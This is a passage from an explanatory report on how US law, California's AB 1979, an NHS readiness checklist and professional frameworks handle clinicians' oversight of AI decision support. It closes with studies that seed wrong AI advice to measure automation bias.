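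Even a good profile needs someone to enforce it, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that sector authorities and digital authorities may each assume the other is responsible for a particular control. This risk is especially high for oversight in hospitals, because the notified body examines the product before sale and may never visit the hospitals where doctors will oversee it.

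## American legal tests of independent clinical judgment

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14, but narrower rules turn parts of human command into legal tests. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software from medical device regulation if, among other things, clinicians can check the basis of its advice. A federal certification rule requires vendors of health record systems to describe the predictive tools they supply. California's AB 1979, signed on 30 September 2026, requires hospitals and practices to protect their clinicians' ability to make their own clinical judgments.

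### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Congress passed the Cures Act exemption in December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on it from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Software escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
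2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

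Only the third and fourth criteria concern command. CITI Program, a training organisation, explains that under the third, the FDA accepts software that informs or influences a clinician's decision but not software that replaces or directs her judgment. Warnings about drug interactions normally qualify, as do order sets that follow a guideline.

Developers apply the criteria to their own products. A product that fails one can still be sold, but it counts as a device and may have to meet the FDA's device requirements. The fourth criterion therefore determines who checks the software, because Congress left the checking to clinicians when they can review each recommendation. If clinicians can review the recommendations but never do, it is possible that nobody outside the company checks the software.

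The 2022 version of the guidance described how a developer can show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, users and patients, and the data required. It should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data it was built on, and how well it performed in validation studies. For an individual patient, the screen should show the relevant facts and identify any that are missing. A sepsis alert might display the low blood pressure and high lactate that raised the score, and note that nobody has recorded a temperature since noon.

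An assessor can check every item on that list without involving a doctor. It is harder to establish whether a doctor can use the explanation to find a mistake. A model may combine a hundred variables, and from a list of the top five a doctor can see which counted most but not whether the combined result makes sense. A test with seeded errors, such as a recommendation based on the previous week's lactate result, would show whether doctors can find mistakes, but the criterion does not require one.

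Time pressure also limits independent review, because a doctor who has two minutes to act cannot review much, however good the display is. The 2022 guidance treated urgency as a factor that worsens automation bias, and its examples of devices included software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a JD Supra bulletin on the 2026 revision, still lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. CITI Program warns that software that reads continuous measurements as a pattern may fall outside the exemption, so a sepsis alert may also fail the first criterion. Many sepsis alerts are therefore probably devices, regardless of what their screens show.

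Considering time pressure is sensible, because a right to review is worth little to a doctor who has too little time to use it. But the assessment depends on the developer's intended use. A tool meant for unhurried review at a desk may be used by a doctor with 15 patients waiting, and the four criteria do not measure how much time she actually has.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports. The four criteria remain because only Congress can change them. The best-known change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, the FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of treatment options. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*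 explains that the agency will now use "enforcement discretion" for software that gives one clinically appropriate recommendation and meets all the other criteria.

Enforcement discretion means the FDA chooses not to apply its device rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not changed its reading of the statute, so a single-recommendation tool is still a device in principle. Covington also notes that the guidance does not explain how developers should decide whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) add that the FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

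The change could affect how doctors behave. A doctor shown three antibiotics has to choose between them, and in doing so she may notice that the patient is allergic to one, whereas she can accept a single proposal with a click. But where guidelines support just one treatment, a developer who has to produce a list will pad it with options that nobody should pick, and doctors will learn to take the top one. An assessor could determine which display works better for a particular product by planting the same wrong recommendation in both and comparing how many doctors catch it.

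### What a record system has to disclose

Most American doctors encounter decision support in an electronic health record system. Authorised bodies certify these systems against federal criteria, one of which covers "decision support interventions". The federal companion guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), distinguishes evidence-based interventions, which apply a published study or guideline, from predictive ones. A reminder that a diabetic patient is due for an eye exam is evidence-based, while a sepsis model trained on past patients is predictive.

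For each kind, the system must support a list of "source attributes", which are facts about where the tool came from and how it works. There are 13 for evidence-based interventions and 31 for predictive ones. The longer list includes:

- the intended patients and users, and the role the developer had in mind for the tool (it "informs, augments, replaces clinical management")
- known risks, and uses that the developer warns against
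- who was in the training data, and what the developer did to make the output fair
- accuracy in the developer's own test data, in outside data and in local data
- studies of whether using the tool improved outcomes such as deaths or length of stay
- how often someone checks and updates the tool

The 31 attributes are much more specific than a general call for transparency, and an assessor can check them one by one. But for 11 of them, the system may indicate that the information is not available. Those 11 include everything on external validation, the evidence on patient outcomes, and the tool's accuracy on local data. The hospital with the sepsis model that did badly elsewhere would want these facts, but a product can be certified without them.

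The system is also only required to let "a limited set of identified users" read the attributes, and the doctor on duty need not be one of them. In practice, the readers may be the committee that decides which tools to switch on. That is useful oversight, but it does not help a doctor looking at a score during a night shift.

A conformance test for this criterion examines the product. It can show that the product contains the attributes, that the right users can open and change them, and that the system flags missing information. The developer must also demonstrate what the programme calls safety-enhanced design, which concerns usability, and meet conditions on testing in real-world use.

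None of this shows whether a reader understands the information. Suppose the sheet for a sepsis model gives its sensitivity as 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of patients with sepsis, but a doctor thinks this means that 80% of alerts are correct. If the model flags 8 of 10 patients with sepsis along with 72 patients who don't have it, its sensitivity is 80%, but only 10% of its alerts are correct. The doctor would trust the alerts far too much. A short quiz would expose her mistake, but the product would pass without one because the criterion doesn't require it.

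The attributes also describe the tool in general, whereas the fourth Cures Act criterion concerns the basis of a particular recommendation. A doctor may know that a model is less accurate in patients with weakened immune systems and still be unable to see why it gave a particular patient a low score.

The system must also let users give feedback on evidence-based interventions, and must be able to export a record of the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. This requirement comes closer to recording what clinicians do, but it does not cover predictive interventions. Certification therefore guarantees that the system can record how doctors respond to the eye-examination reminder but not to the sepsis model, even though the sepsis model's errors are harder to spot.

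The guide *Decision support interventions* explains that a vendor must fill in the attributes only for tools it supplies as part of its certified product. If a hospital buys its sepsis model elsewhere, the vendor's record system must have room for the attributes, but the vendor does not have to provide them.

The criterion may change. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, including this one. The source attributes, which the responsible federal office calls "AI model card" requirements, were still in force when the proposal came out. A hospital that wants to build a checklist on the attributes should first find out whether a final rule has altered them. It could also write the list into its purchasing contracts,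 so that vendors would have to keep providing the information even if the federal rule changes.

### How California's wording changed

AB 1979 is the most direct of the three rules because it addresses the clinician's judgment itself. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which becomes section 22758.5 of California's Business and Professions Code and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, the health facility, clinic or doctor's practice "shall take reasonable steps to ensure" that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment in their care of a patient".

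The statute also bars a facility from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in work that legally requires a licence, or to "independently perform" such work. It exempts tools for reminders, booking and other communication that involves no professional judgment.

Earlier versions were much stricter:

- In March, the bill banned AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). Read literally, this would have outlawed most clinical decision support.
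- In early April, the ban covered only AI that "replaces" professional judgment. Doctors' and hospitals' groups told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), that this was still too vague and would amount to a ban in practice.
- On 23 April, the ban gave way to two duties, which the California Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) summarises. Facilities had to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when reviewing and approving a decision based on it.
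- In June, "exercises" became "retains the ability to exercise", as the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show.
- On 2 July, the rule against decisions based solely on the software disappeared, and "ensure" became "take reasonable steps to ensure". The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) calls these amendments "moderately significant".

That description seems too mild. The signed text changed the test from what clinicians do, as in the April text, to what they are able to do. A hospital whose doctors rubber-stamped every alert could have violated the April version, but under the signed version it can argue that they were always free to use their own judgment.

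The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, had argued in April for a "human in command" standard and rejected a human-in-the-loop model in which AI does the substantive work and the clinician signs off. Whether the signed law meets that standard depends on how much "ability" requires. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Ability could cover the first three, but it does not cover fitting intentions, so a doctor can have the ability to judge without using it.

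The enforcement provisions also changed. According to the Board of Behavioral Sciences' summary, the July version set out penalties for licensed facilities and clinics as well as for physicians. The signed section names no penalty for facilities, although they carry the main duty. It places violations by physicians under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards and lets licensing boards seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Hospitals could still face other existing remedies, but the section does not specify the possible consequences.

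### Sixty approvals in three minutes

Batch approval is a good test of the difference between being able to exercise independent judgment and actually exercising it. Suppose a hospital's software queues its less urgent proposals, such as repeat blood tests and changes of antibiotic, and a doctor finds 60 of them waiting near the end of her shift. Each proposal links to the values behind it, but she selects all 60 and approves them in three minutes, or three seconds each, without opening any of the links.

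The federal rules barely address the doctor herself. The links help the developer show that she could review the basis of each recommendation, and the certified record system can display its source attributes whether or not anyone looks at them. The "select all" button could weaken the developer's case because it suggests that the product is designed for doctors to rely primarily on the recommendations.

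Under California's April wording, the hospital would have had serious difficulty arguing that the clinician exercised independent judgment on 60 proposals in three minutes, unless she had already done the thinking. She might have examined all the patients on her ward round and read their results an hour earlier, then used the three minutes to record her decisions. An approval log would look the same in either case, but a log of the records she opened earlier that day might show the difference.

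Under the signed wording, the answer depends on why she was so fast. If a proper check takes two minutes, 60 proposals need two hours. A doctor with only 20 minutes can check ten of them, so she was allowed to judge the other 50 but didn't have time to. A hospital that knew this and did nothing would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps. If she had two quiet hours and used only three minutes, the hospital has a much better defence, and her own conduct comes under scrutiny.

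The doctor's own conduct then falls under the standard of care. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes this as the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful and prudent physicians would ordinarily use in similar circumstances. It also notes that California does not require a doctor to deal with patients in real time, as long as the care meets that standard. Reviewing proposals in a queue is therefore lawful in itself, and approving several together is presumably lawful too when they are simple and the doctor knows the patients.

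A regulator might instead argue that, with approval this quick, the software was performing the licensed work independently. But a licensed doctor did approve each order, and the statute does not define how much review a doctor must do for the software not to count as acting independently. Until a board or court decides such a case, a hospital would be unwise to rely on either answer.

### Can anyone score "reasonable steps"?

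The table compares the rules and includes the April draft because only that version required clinicians to exercise their judgment.

| Rule | What has to be true | Who has to act | What can remain unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification criterion | Information about the tool is available to selected users | Vendor of the record system | That the treating doctor sees or understands it |
| Cures Act, fourth criterion | The clinician can review the basis of a recommendation | Software developer | That she has time to review it, or does so |
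| AB 1979 as signed | The clinician can exercise independent judgment | Hospital or practice | That she exercises it |
| AB 1979, April draft | The clinician exercises independent judgment | Hospital or practice | That her judgment is any good |

One argument for the looser wording is that a hospital cannot control a doctor's judgment. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, argued on behalf of the California Hospital Association that a duty to "ensure" independent judgment was "structurally unenforceable", because the institution would be liable for judgment that only the practitioner can exercise. This is a fair point, since a hospital can give a doctor time, information and authority but cannot exercise judgment for her. After the amendments, the association's *Bill Tracker* listed its position as neutral.

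A coalition that included Kaiser Permanente and Epic, a large vendor of record systems, told the California Assembly that the April version would force them to create new audit and documentation processes to demonstrate independent judgment. If the result were a box labelled "I have exercised my independent judgment", doctors would tick it as automatically as they click "accept", and regulators would have worse evidence than before. Flexible wording avoids this problem, suits both solo practices and large hospitals, and will not go out of date when the software changes.

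The opposite argument is that "reasonable steps" leaves an assessor with nothing to score, because the statute lists no steps, thresholds or indicators. One assessor might accept a policy and a training session, while another might want proof that doctors catch wrong advice, and both could defend their view. Hospitals may learn what is reasonable only after a patient is harmed and someone brings a case.

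Borrowing from the standard of care would help, since boards and courts have long experience of judging what reasonable doctors do. But that standard depends on what careful colleagues ordinarily do, which makes it risky to apply to a new technology. If approving alerts in bulk becomes normal practice across the state, a doctor who does it will appear to meet the standard. The California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a companion bill that did not become law, would have added at least one specific requirement, that facilities tell staff they were authorised to override the software where their judgment or the standard of care called for it.

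The objection is right about the statute's text but overstated, because a doctor's ability to judge the software's advice is easier to measure than the vague wording suggests. A hospital can compare the time she has with the time a proper review takes, check her permissions, and count the clicks needed to reject a recommendation. It can also run a simulation with seeded errors at a realistic workload. If doctors miss most of the errors even when they know they are being tested and are trying hard, they lack that ability in those conditions, regardless of the hospital's policy.

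A good result in such a simulation would support a hospital's claim to have complied with California's AB 1979, but it would not show that the same doctors use the tested ability in routine care. Showing that would require evidence from live care. The bill's April wording would have made such evidence relevant, but the signed wording leaves it optional.

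## Hospital checklists and professional frameworks

California's AB 1979 leaves hospitals to decide which steps are reasonable, and many will look for a checklist. In September 2026, Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues at George Eliot Hospital NHS Trust, which runs a district general hospital in Nuneaton, England, published one in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation*. It has 46 items, based on problems in the trust's earlier AI projects, for a team to settle before a system goes live.

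### How gaps became items

Most of the lessons came from two projects. The first was software that looks for fractures in X-rays. The emergency and radiology departments already used it routinely, with clinicians reviewing its output. The second was an AI-supported pathway for prostate MRI scans. It was still being piloted, and the team learned more from it about governance and validation than about daily use.

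The fracture project supplied evidence from a study of cases in which clinicians and the software disagreed, and from an improvement programme in which staff made a small change, checked its effect and adjusted it. The team listed the recurring gaps and discussed them with clinicians, safety officers, data specialists and AI developers. They kept an item if it was a recurrent requirement, a precondition for safety, or a document needed for safe implementation, and reworded items so that "evidence or comments" could support each one.

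The table shows the requirements that bear most directly on oversight. The last column is illustrative and does not come from the checklist.

| Gap during deployment | Resulting requirement | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear what to do when clinician and AI disagree | Defined escalation pathway | The written pathway, and night staff who can say whom to call |
| Automation bias in borderline cases | Training on the AI's limits and on when to override | Results of practice on cases with wrong outputs |
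| Staff confidence varied between shifts | Role-specific training before deployment | Training records matched to the roster |
| Staff found problems only after they had occurred | Monitoring metrics and feedback loops | Named metrics, review dates and a person responsible |
| Unclear role of the prostate software | Explicit statement of role and intended use | The statement, and a short quiz for users |
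| No criteria for stopping | Stop rules and suspension triggers | A rule with a number in it, and the name of whoever can apply it |

The escalation pathway usefully adds to the five capabilities in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because a junior doctor who disagrees with the software may need a senior colleague more than a way to reject its output. But the requirements mostly list things that must exist, and the phrase "evidence or comments" lets a hospital support an item with a comment alone.

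### Scoring the two deployments

Members of the trust's AI and governance team then applied the checklist to the same two projects, rating each item as it stood when the system went live or the pilot began. An item scored 1 if it was present, 0.5 if partially present and 0 if absent.

| Domain | Items | Fracture software | Prostate pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case definition | 7 | 6 (86%) | 5 (71%) |
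| Clinical safety and accountability | 7 | 6 (86%) | 5 (71%) |
| Local validation and performance | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3 (50%) |
| Workforce readiness and human factors | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |
| Operational and technical integration | 5 | 4 (80%) | 3 (60%) |
| Information governance and ethics | 6 | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) |
| Procurement, liability and financial risk | 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) |
| Monitoring, evaluation and stop rules | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |

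Both projects had all their information governance in place, but they did worst on monitoring and stop rules, followed by workforce readiness. These domains matter most for whether anyone can notice a problem and act on it.

The points add up to 35 out of 46 (76%) for the fracture software and 29 (63%) for the prostate pathway. Adesuyi and colleagues do not calculate these totals, and they are right not to, because 76% would make the fracture software seem fairly safe even though it went live with two of the five points for monitoring and stop rules. They suggest that later versions might have "red flag" requirements. If a deployment had to meet these regardless of its other scores, good documentation could not compensate for a missing stop rule.

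The percentages also depend on very few judgments. The two projects differ by 20 points on workforce readiness, which is one item. A score of 3 out of 5 could mean three items present and two absent, or one present and four partial. All 16 domain scores are whole numbers, which would be unlikely if the raters had used the half mark freely, so they may have treated most items as yes or no.

The team did not measure agreement between the raters, for example by calculating kappa or an intraclass correlation. The raters already knew the projects and discussed their ratings with other stakeholders. Discussion may well improve a rating, but the final ratings then don't show how much people differed beforehand.

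Adesuyi and colleagues consider circularity the most important limit of the study. A checklist built from the fracture software's failures will find those failures when applied to the same software. They therefore claim only face validity (the items look sensible to the people involved) and content validity (the items cover the subject), and only within their own trust.

Even the claim of content validity has weak support. Developers of such tools often use a Delphi process, in which experts rate the items over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. They may also calculate a content validity index, based on the share of experts who consider an item relevant. The team did neither and had no outside panel. Both main projects involved medical images, so the checklist may lack items that matter for a sepsis alert, such as the number of interruptions per shift.

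A checklist can draw on the literature instead of one hospital's experience. *Advancing infection prevention and control through artificial intelligence* derives 41 items for infection control teams from 100 published studies and adds ratings of maturity and priority. This method tends to miss failures because hospitals rarely publish them. The Nuneaton team knew how its own projects had gone wrong, and its account of unclear escalation and missing stop rules is valuable even without a validated score.

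Adesuyi and colleagues say the checklist is a guide for discussion and should not yet be used for scoring. They plan to try it in other NHS trusts with independent raters, measure how well the raters agree, and see whether the gaps it identifies predict later problems. Testing prediction matters most, because a hospital needs to know whether a low score means problems are more likely.

### Indicators, thresholds and assessors

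Four American documents are written for a wider audience than a single trust. One is the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. It lists metrics for AI decision support. Another, *Proposed Policy Positions* from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), describes for policymakers what oversight should involve.

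The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI on 17 September 2025. Its seven elements include governance, quality monitoring and staff training, according to Mondaq's summary. On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Agentic AI is software that can carry out tasks with some independence. Aarathi Kallur co-wrote a summary of the framework.

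A hospital that wants to score oversight needs an indicator, a threshold and an assessor. The table shows how fully each document supplies them. The Joint Commission and AMA entries are based on the two summaries.

| Document | Indicator of oversight | Threshold | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS checklist | Presence of each item | None | The lead for the deployment, with colleagues |
| CHAI framework | Share of outputs overridden for safety reasons | None | Developer or hospital |
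| AMIA positions | None, but conditions for proper oversight | None | Institutional bodies, without details |
| Joint Commission guidance | None, but training and monitoring duties | None | The hospital, with voluntary certification planned |
| AMA framework | None, but questions about evidence and authority | None | The care provider |

Only CHAI names a metric for what overseers do, the rate of safety-related overrides. An override counts as safety-related when a clinician rejects or modifies an output and records a reason such as possible harm. Like any override log, the metric misses unsafe outputs that nobody caught. CHAI recommends tracking the rate over time and prioritizing fixes that keep the same problem from recurring. This is sensible, but a falling rate may only mean that clinicians have stopped checking outputs or recording reasons.

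CHAI's metric for task completion time has a similar weakness. It treats shorter times as a possible sign of good design, but doctors can also finish faster by accepting every recommendation unread. The framework also includes a "human-in-the-loop evaluation", in which clinicians rated 426 answers from a medical question-answering tool for correctness, completeness and potential harm. These ratings are evidence about the tool's answers, but do not show whether a doctor on duty would catch a bad one.

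AMIA comes closest to an indicator when it replaces the single human in the loop with four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the tool. The clinical loop covers who receives an output and whether they accept, modify or override it. The governance loop covers which tools the hospital deploys and on what evidence, and the learning loop covers monitoring and updates. An assessor could use these loops to locate a failure. If a sepsis alert becomes less accurate after an update, for instance, the problem belongs to the learning loop, and retraining the ward doctors will not solve it.

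CHAI suggests thresholds for the software itself: at least 90% of outputs should agree with specialty guidelines, every citation should be verifiable, and fewer than 5% of outputs with references should contain hallucinations (made-up content). It gives no benchmark for safety-related overrides, which makes sense because the right override rate depends on how often the software is wrong, whereas a lower hallucination rate is always better.

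The AMA framework needs thresholds more than the others do. Kallur reports its principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A sepsis system might start by giving advice, gain permission to order blood cultures after a year of good results, and lose that permission if its accuracy drops. At each step, someone must decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and the summary gives no figure for this. Abu Dhabi's health regulator took a similar approach in October 2026. Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) reports that later standards will set the thresholds there.

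In June 2026, the AMA promised to help establish standards for evaluating and validating AI decision support, so such standards were still to come. It would also be worth evaluating the doctors who oversee the software, because a hospital that relies on them to catch the software's errors should have evidence that they can.

AMIA's position on risk shows what can happen without such evidence. AMIA says that keeping humans in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, but it also notes that clinician-mediated decision support is generally seen as lower risk. If regulators examined that software less closely as a result, Green's objection to oversight rules would apply.

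Under most of these documents, people involved in the deployment do the assessment. In the NHS checklist, the clinical lead for the pathway coordinates the answers, with input from safety and information specialists, before the trust's usual governance groups decide whether to go live. CHAI (2025) intends its Responsible AI Checklist first for self-review and then as a self-report for independent review. The teams that develop and implement the software fill it in.

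Self-assessment costs little, and insiders know where the problems are. But a lead who has spent a year preparing a launch has a reason to mark a doubtful item as present. AMIA says it is inadequate to rely on industry or clinicians alone. It praises the independent review of apps for Medicare patients but doesn't propose an equivalent for a hospital's sepsis alert. The Joint Commission would be a natural independent reviewer, since it already inspects hospitals, but its guidance is not binding. When that guidance was published, the practical playbooks and the voluntary certification programme based on them were still to come.

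### One item, two honest assessors

An item such as "staff are trained to override the system" can be ambiguous when only some staff have been trained. Suppose a hospital is about to launch a sepsis alert on wards with 60 doctors on the roster. All 51 permanent doctors have been trained and have practised rejecting an alert on a test copy of the software. The other nine are locums, who cover many of the night shifts and have had no training.

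The first assessor checks the training register, which lists permanent staff, finds all 51 names and marks the item as present. The second visits at night, meets two locums who don't know how to cancel the orders, and marks it as absent. Both can defend their reading, because the item does not specify who counts as staff, whether "trained" means having attended or being able to do it, or where "partially present" begins. In a domain of five items, this disagreement changes the score by 20 points.

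A version that leaves less to interpretation might read:

This checklist item measures the share of doctors, including locums, rostered during the first four weeks on wards using the alert who have rejected a recommendation and cancelled its orders in a test copy of the current version, under their own login and within two minutes. The evidence is the roster on the day of go-live and the log of the test copy. A doctor with no successful attempt in the log counts as not having done it. The item is scored as present at 95% or more, partially present from 80% to below 95%, and absent below 80% or if there is no log.

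Both assessors now divide 51 by 60, get 85% and mark the item as partially present. The percentages and time limit are invented, and a hospital could justify others, but it has to set them before anyone sees the results.

Testing every doctor matters here because assessors who test different samples can reach different scores. If each assessor tested a separate random sample of 20 of the 60 doctors, and only the 51 could complete the task, the two scores would differ about 40% of the time, despite the precise wording. By chance, one sample might contain one untrained locum and the other sample five. A hospital too large to test everyone should draw one sample and let both assessors score the same results. The hospital would still need two people to score a set of real deployments independently, because only that would show whether the new wording works.

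The new item is more reliable because it tests only whether doctors can operate the override. Testing whether they can recognise a wrong recommendation requires a separate item, with seeded errors and its own pass mark.

Willingness to override the AI is even harder to turn into a checklist item. A doctor may know that a recommendation is wrong and how to override it, but still hesitate because she expects blame if the patient gets worse. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that AMA delegates adopted a policy in November 2026 to seek laws that protect doctors from liability when they decline to follow an AI tool's recommendation. A hospital could address part of the problem itself by putting its own protection in writing and asking doctors anonymously whether they trust it.

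### Do checklists become paperwork?

Langer and colleagues warned that checklists can miss ineffective oversight and grow without end. Adesuyi and colleagues call it a legitimate concern that staff in hospitals short of resources could see their checklist as another layer of bureaucracy. They reply that the checklist is meant to bring together evidence from existing documents, not duplicate them. NHS hospitals already carry out data protection assessments, and a national safety standard, DCB0160, requires them to identify hazards and write a safety case when they deploy health software.

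Several departments share the work of an AI deployment, and each can finish its own forms without noticing that nobody has written a stop rule. A single list addresses this part of the problem well, because a blank beside "stop rules" is hard to overlook before launch. The trust's experience supports this, since it had completed its information governance but not its monitoring.

The reply is less convincing for the items that matter most for oversight. The team matched eight of its requirements to existing frameworks, but only two, the escalation pathway and the stop rules, to DCB0160. It matched the training, validation and monitoring requirements to World Health Organization guidance and to research frameworks on how organisations adopt technology, none of which obliges a hospital to produce documents. A thorough safety case might cover some of this, for example by listing automation bias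 as a hazard. But if other processes had reliably produced the evidence, the two projects would probably have scored better on workforce readiness and monitoring. For these items, the hospital has to do new work or record that the evidence is missing.

The team did not measure completion time or run formal usability tests, so the workload is unknown. It suggests shorter versions for low-risk tools, which would help, provided that they keep the items on overrides and stop rules. It also wants future studies to count the actions that result from each completed checklist, which would be a fair test of whether the checklist is just paperwork. If staff complete it for 20 deployments and never postpone a launch, retrain a shift or add a stop rule as a result, either all 20 deployments were ready or the checklist is not affecting decisions.

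## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

To test whether clinicians recognise wrong AI advice, researchers plant errors in the advice and count how many the clinicians catch. A checklist can't measure this, though it can record that a hospital has trained its doctors to override an AI system.

### How the experiments work

Researchers assemble patient cases with known answers, attach AI advice to each case, and make some of the advice wrong. Most use vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient. Clinicians work through the cases, and the researchers compare their decisions with the right answers.

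The participants should resemble the people who will use the system, because specialists at a teaching hospital may catch errors that a junior doctor would miss. The errors also need to be realistic and possible to detect. Almost any doctor will reject a recommendation to treat sepsis with ten times the normal dose of a drug, and no doctor can spot an error if the chart is missing the fact that would expose it.

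If an AI product were wrong 2% of the time, a doctor would have to work through about 500 cases to see ten errors. Researchers therefore include far more wrong advice, often in 30% to 50% of cases. This keeps the experiment short but may make participants suspicious, so some researchers start with correct advice to build trust.

The researchers also need an outcome and a comparison. The outcome might be the accuracy of the final diagnosis, a score for the reasoning behind it, or the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow. The comparison might be with clinicians who receive correct advice or no advice, and the choice affects what the result means.

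*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
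|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The effect may have more to do with advice in general than with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate with either label.

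Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study, a randomised vignette experiment with 457 clinicians. They used systematically biased advice, which is wrong in a consistent way, such as always suspecting pneumonia in older patients. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), this advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

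### Trials with language models

Recent trials use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

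Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. The researchers gave 22 physicians the unmodified recommendations and gave the other 22 a version with errors inserted into three of the six.

Akhtar and colleagues (2025) set out the scoring for *Trust or Verify?* when they registered the trial. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for each part, and the researchers converted the points into a percentage. Three assessors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

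Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI, 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

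However, the gap reflects the lost benefit of correct advice as well as automation bias. Suppose a doctor would get 70% of cases right on her own and 90% with correct advice. If she spots every wrong recommendation and uses her own judgment instead, she will still score 20 points lower on those cases than a colleague who received correct advice, even though nothing misled her. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from doctors following wrong advice.

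The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that were wrong in three of six vignettes. To counter automation bias, it also showed one group ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating and traffic light came from averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians shown this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

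This result is encouraging, but the traffic light does more than remind physicians to be careful, because it gives them a second opinion on the particular case. It should help less when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. Physicians who learn to trust the light may also stop checking recommendations marked green, which would shift their automation bias from the recommendation to the light.

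Clinicians also miss errors in routine messages to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*). Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits (Epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately, though 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

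### Do explanations, training or experience help?

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people find errors, though Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the US Cures Act both rely on the idea that they do.

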